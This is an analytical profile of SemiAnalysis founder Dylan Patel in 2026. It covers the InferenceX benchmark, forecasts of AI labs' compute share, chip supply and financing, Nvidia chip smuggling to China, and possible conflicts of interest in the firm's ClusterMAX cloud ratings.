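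In a hypothetical example Patel gave Sequoia Capital, a machine serves 100 users at 10 tokens a second each, or 1,000 tokens a second in total. The same machine could instead serve a single user at 250 tokens a second. It costs the same to run either way, so each token from the faster service costs four times as much. If the machine costs $3.60 an hour, for instance, a million tokens cost $1 in the first case and $4 in the second.

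A company that needs to process documents overnight should choose the cheap setting. A programmer waiting for code may be glad to pay four times as much for the fast one, because their time costs more than the tokens. AI companies already charge extra for faster service, and Patel says his own staff use it almost all the time, which must account for some of the $11 million bill.

InferenceX tries many settings between these extremes and plots the best ones as a curve. A setting belongs on the curve if no other gives more total output at the same speed per user. Comparing whole curves prevents a common trick, in which a company compares its own chip at its best setting with a competitor's chip at a bad one. The system also plots cost and electricity use against speed. SemiAnalysis publishes the settings behind every result, so an engineer can download and use the best one for a given chip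 and model.

A research firm could hardly afford the hardware for these tests. Patel says that companies have contributed more than $50 million of it, and that adding Google's and Amazon's chips would bring the total above $100 million. He named CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI as contributors. Nvidia and AMD help with the software. Several of these companies make or rent out the chips being tested, so they have an interest in the results. SemiAnalysis publishes the test settings, which limits how far anyone could skew a result unnoticed. In its launch post, it reported that AMD won at some speeds and Nvidia at others.

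The choice of models is harder to make neutral. InferenceX can only test models that their developers have released, and Patel says that many of those suit Nvidia's hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shaped the parts of its V3 model to fit an Nvidia chip, and Google's TPUs run it badly, though they run Google's own models very well. A poor TPU score on one of these models may therefore reflect the model's design as much as the chip. The launch post had promised TPU results within two months, but in June 2026 Patel was still describing them as a future addition. But model design does not always decide the result. In September 2026, Wallstreetcn reported a SemiAnalysis finding that Google's Ironwood TPU delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200.

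## Patel's role in 2026 as analyst, commentator and investor

In early December 2026 Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, is still its chief executive and chief analyst. His name is on all twelve articles that SemiAnalysis listed in its newsletter between 5 October and 12 November, on subjects as different as a wind-powered datacenter in Inner Mongolia and the value for money of AI subscriptions. He is the first-named author of only one, about Nvidia after Jensen Huang's resignation, so his colleagues probably do much of the writing.

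Patel uses his personal X account, @dylan522p, to comment on chip and AI news, share the firm's work and offer consulting, so his posts also bring in business. The firm's own account reaches influential people too. In September 2026 it posted stories about poor security at small cloud companies. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose current company rents from such clouds, then publicly urged them to improve (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0*).

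He explains his views at greatest length on podcasts, especially Dwarkesh Patel's. The two aren't related, but Dwarkesh Patel has introduced him as his roommate, so these are conversations between friends.

### Two labs with most of the compute

Patel made his boldest forecast of the year in August, in Dwarkesh Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026). He counts computing power, or compute, as belonging to whoever finally uses it, so the two labs' share includes what they rent in datacenters built by other companies. By that measure, OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the compute that came online in 2026.

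Patel's argument starts with what a buyer can afford to pay for compute. The industry measures large amounts of compute by the power the chips need, and he put the cost of a megawatt's worth at $10 million to $15 million. This must be a yearly figure, because building a megawatt of AI datacenter now costs about $60 million. OpenAI earned less than the compute cost when it ran GPT-4 on Nvidia's Hopper chips. By August 2026, Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million per megawatt.

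A startup that would earn $20 million a year from the same megawatt couldn't pay more than that in rent for long. Anthropic could pay $30 million and still have $20 million left for salaries, research and more compute. Patel also said that Anthropic had become profitable in the second quarter and that OpenAI might do so in the third, which means they can pay for more of their growth from revenue instead of investors' money.

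Patel expects the industry to invest a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. If it invests $1.5 trillion in 2027, the three-year total will be about $4.5 trillion. The labs are getting about $0.33 trillion worth this year, so to reach half the total, or $2.25 trillion, they would need roughly 55 percent of everything added in the next two years. That is a big jump from a third this year, but it is possible if they can outbid everyone else.

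Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at the research firm Bernstein, made the best case for doubt when he and Patel appeared on a panel on 23 October, though he wasn't replying to this forecast. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, Rasgon said that companies renting out compute on short contracts might be taking in around $50 billion per gigawatt by some estimates, and he asked how long that could last. That equals the $50 million per megawatt that Anthropic was earning at its best, so a lab paying such rents on all its compute would have nothing left over. The labs' advantage therefore depends on long contracts at lower prices, or on earning even more from each megawatt. Patel is aware of the problem, and he and Dwarkesh Patel also discussed how the labs' own bidding would push prices up.

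Some of the labs' suppliers may not want this outcome either. In Long Yue's *Inference May Surpass Oil as the World's Largest Market*, a Chinese account of Patel's Sequoia Capital interview, Patel says Anthropic does almost all its pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, on Google's TPUs. Google competes with Anthropic and could keep more of those chips for itself. Patel also told Sequoia Capital that Huang finances smaller cloud companies to create a "multipolar world". If a few large companies that design their own chips bought all the compute, Nvidia would have little bargaining power.

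### Chips and borrowed money

Patel expects compute to stay scarce because each new generation of models can do more useful work, which increases demand faster than the supply of chips grows. On the October panel he named substrates, the layered bases that connect chips to the circuit boards beneath them, as one of the tightest parts of the supply chain. The Japanese companies that supply substrates have been cautious about expanding, which limits the production of both AI accelerators and ordinary processors.

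Memory is the other main shortage. Rasgon explained that the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators takes three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary computer memory. A factory that switches to making it therefore produces several fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte it makes for AI companies. New factory space will arrive mostly in 2028 and 2029. Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that ASML's lithography machines would be the biggest constraint by 2030.

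He is less worried about electricity. A datacenter that can't get enough grid power can install gas turbines, engines or fuel cells on site, while a chip factory has no substitute for a missing machine. He estimated that close to 50 gigawatts of datacenters would be under construction in 2027, about 35 of them in the United States.

By October, Patel was also talking about money as a limit. He said that companies other than the hyperscalers account for nearly half the demand for new construction. Most can't borrow enough unless a customer with good credit signs a long contract for the compute, and even a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't make borrowing cheap. He said one company building a cluster for Anthropic sold bonds paying 12 percent interest at 95 percent of face value. He put the yield at nearly 15 percent, which is right if the bonds mature in about two years. If they mature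 in five, the yield is about 13.4 percent.

Nvidia has begun to help with this. In one arrangement Patel described, Nvidia agrees to rent a cloud company's new cluster at a price that leaves the cloud company almost no profit. Lenders then know the cluster will have at least one paying customer. If the cloud company finds another customer at a higher price, Nvidia takes a share of the extra revenue.

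Three weeks after the panel, SemiAnalysis cut its own forecasts for spending on AI accelerators. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) summarized the update, which the firm sent to clients on 13 November. SemiAnalysis now expected buyers to spend $627 billion in 2027, 19 percent less than it had forecast 11 days earlier, and $796 billion in 2029, 41 percent less. The cuts for 2027 to 2030 totaled about $1.6 trillion.

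456X Semi-AI is a little-known newsletter, but the reasons it reports fit what Patel had said in public. The AI labs had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, and lenders and shareholders had become more cautious. The third reason was political. The firm estimated that the American midterm results had delayed 5.8 gigawatts of datacenters, which suggests that Patel had been too relaxed about getting power and sites in the United States, even if generators are easy to find.

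The cut weakens the August forecast but doesn't refute it. Patel's argument depends on the labs' revenue continuing to grow quickly, and that growth had slowed. But tighter lending hurts smaller cloud companies and their customers most, so OpenAI and Anthropic could still end up with most of a smaller total. Hyperscalers are the rivals most likely to gain, because they have large profits and can borrow more cheaply than either lab.

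### Nvidia's chips in China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) presented these controls as one way for the United States to keep its lead, and estimated that the country had more than 70 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Patel now puts more emphasis on how badly the controls leak. In August 2026 he said that China was getting less than a tenth of new compute. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and five colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

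Their public evidence comes from customs records, and the stronger part of it is price. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much. China also reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, but this gap alone does not prove smuggling. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell.

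They valued these shipments at about $11 billion or more in 2026, which is far short of 1.5 gigawatts of hardware. At about $60 billion a gigawatt, $11 billion would buy less than 0.4 gigawatts even if servers made up only half of that cost. The rest of the estimate depends on the firm's private sources and on other routes, including re-exports from the United States, which the authors believe are the largest source.

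The basic claim is still well supported. At a Senate hearing the day before the article appeared, Huang testified that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026). Nanos and his co-authors also pointed to a gap that requires no smuggling, since Chinese companies may legally build datacenters in the United States and use them from abroad.

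Huang has made the strongest public case against the controls themselves. According to The Transcript Desk's interview summary, *Will Nvidia's moat persist?*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that US restrictions on selling AI chips to China risk losing developers and technical standards to Chinese competitors. Developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will write software for someone else's, and other countries may later adopt that software and the chips it runs on.

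Huang sells the chips in question, so he has an obvious interest. But part of Dylan Patel's analysis supports him. Patel sees free Chinese models built to suit Nvidia's chips, such as DeepSeek's, as Nvidia's real advantage. Nvidia could lose that advantage if the controls push Chinese developers toward Huawei. In October, SemiAnalysis published a long article on how closely DeepSeek and Huawei now work together.

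The smuggling suggests otherwise, because Chinese buyers would not pay middlemen and risk losing the goods if Huawei's chips were good enough and easy to get. So the controls probably slow Chinese AI companies today, and Huang's warning is about what happens once Huawei catches up. Which matters more depends on how long Huawei takes to catch up.

### Praise and criticism of Nvidia

Nvidia is also the hardest test of Patel's independence, because SemiAnalysis needs its cooperation and sells research to companies and investors that depend heavily on Nvidia's success. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2026, Huang put the SemiAnalysis logo on screen and, by Patel's account, spent five minutes on an InferenceX result in which Nvidia scored highest. Patel told The Information that several days later he published a pessimistic note about Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. He offered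 this as proof that flattery does not influence him.

The note is good evidence on that narrow point. Patel had something to lose, since Nvidia had once briefly barred him from its events after he published part of a planned announcement. But SemiAnalysis also has a commercial reason to criticize Nvidia. Investors who own Nvidia shares will pay as much for early bad news as for good news, and a firm that only praised Nvidia would soon lose them as clients.

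The November forecast is stronger evidence because it was specific. According to 456X Semi-AI, SemiAnalysis cut its estimates of Nvidia's datacenter revenue by 22 percent for the first year affected and by 66 percent for the fourth. Nvidia accounted for most of the total reduction, while estimates for Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, fell little. A company trying to stay in Nvidia's favor would probably not have published this forecast.

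### Startups, cloud ratings and trading rules

Patel's investments raise a different problem, because he can gain personally when the companies he backs do well. He reportedly holds stakes in about 20 startups. He invested in Prime Intellect and raised money for Fluidstack. Both companies rent out AI chips, and SemiAnalysis rates such companies in a system called ClusterMAX.

The ratings influence where customers spend a lot of money. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* describes hands-on tests, document checks and customer interviews, with ten criteria including security, networking, reliability and price. The testers judge each company against its competitors, so a high rating for one makes the others look worse.

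In the second edition, Prime Intellect got a Bronze and Fluidstack Gold. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists the results for 85 companies:

| Rating | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 1 | CoreWeave |
| Gold | 5 | Fluidstack |
| Silver | 12 | |
| Bronze | 19 | Prime Intellect |
| Underperforming | 22 | |
| Unavailable for testing | 26 | |

Prime Intellect's Bronze rating suggests that Patel's investment did not get the company a flattering review, but the rating was not harsh either. Bronze is the lowest level that SemiAnalysis recommends, and 22 of the 59 companies it could test did worse.

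Fluidstack's Gold rating put it among the top six, and it was the only company to enter that level for the first time. Patel shares the byline of the review, *Fluidstack*, with Nanos and Nishball. They reported serious faults. The first two clusters they tried used different management software, but each had a known security hole. Some automatic health checks were switched off, and a badly written script made users wait more than a minute to start a job on a single machine.

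Fluidstack's engineers fixed the first security hole within minutes of hearing about it and the second in under an hour, and they added missing software within a day. The reviewers were very impressed and gave the company's speed and helpfulness a lot of weight. That is reasonable, because a cloud company's customers will need its support staff. But rating support is a matter of judgment, and a reviewer's goodwill toward a company could most easily affect the result here, even unintentionally. An ordinary customer also might not get the same attention as a tester who is about to publish a rating.

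Nothing in the review shows that Patel's tie to Fluidstack affected the outcome. But the review on the ratings website does not mention the tie, so a reader comparing cloud companies there would have no reason to consider it. SemiAnalysis replaced these ratings with a third edition in September 2026.

CoreWeave, the only company rated Platinum, gave InferenceX hardware and also advertises its rating. Its page *SemiAnalysis's Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* features a conversation between Patel and CoreWeave's chief technology officer. CoreWeave may well deserve the rating, but both companies benefit from the arrangement, which gives CoreWeave an endorsement and SemiAnalysis publicity for its ratings.

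SemiAnalysis and a dismissed employee sued each other in 2026, and accounts differ on who sued first. The former employee claims to have been pressured to use inside information from Fluidstack. The firm alleges that the former employee committed misconduct and took trade secrets. Each side disputes the other's claims, and neither set of allegations is a court finding.

SemiAnalysis has rules on trading and inside information. According to its *Compliance Polices*, all staff need approval before every personal trade, and the firm restricts trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, as well as any others that feature prominently in recent or planned articles. A qualified supervisor reviews research for institutional investors before it goes out, but not the newsletter. The firm hired an outside company to set up the program and says its research practices meet the standards of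 FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, although the firm is not a member. The newsletter's version, *Compliance Policies*, leaves out the requirement for approval before every trade.

These rules deal much better with public shares than with stakes in startups. A trading limit can stop an analyst from buying a stock just before publishing good news about it, but it does not remove the financial interest of someone who already owns part of a private company and plans to keep it for years. Neither version includes a promise to tell readers when Patel has invested in a company under review or when that company is a paying client.
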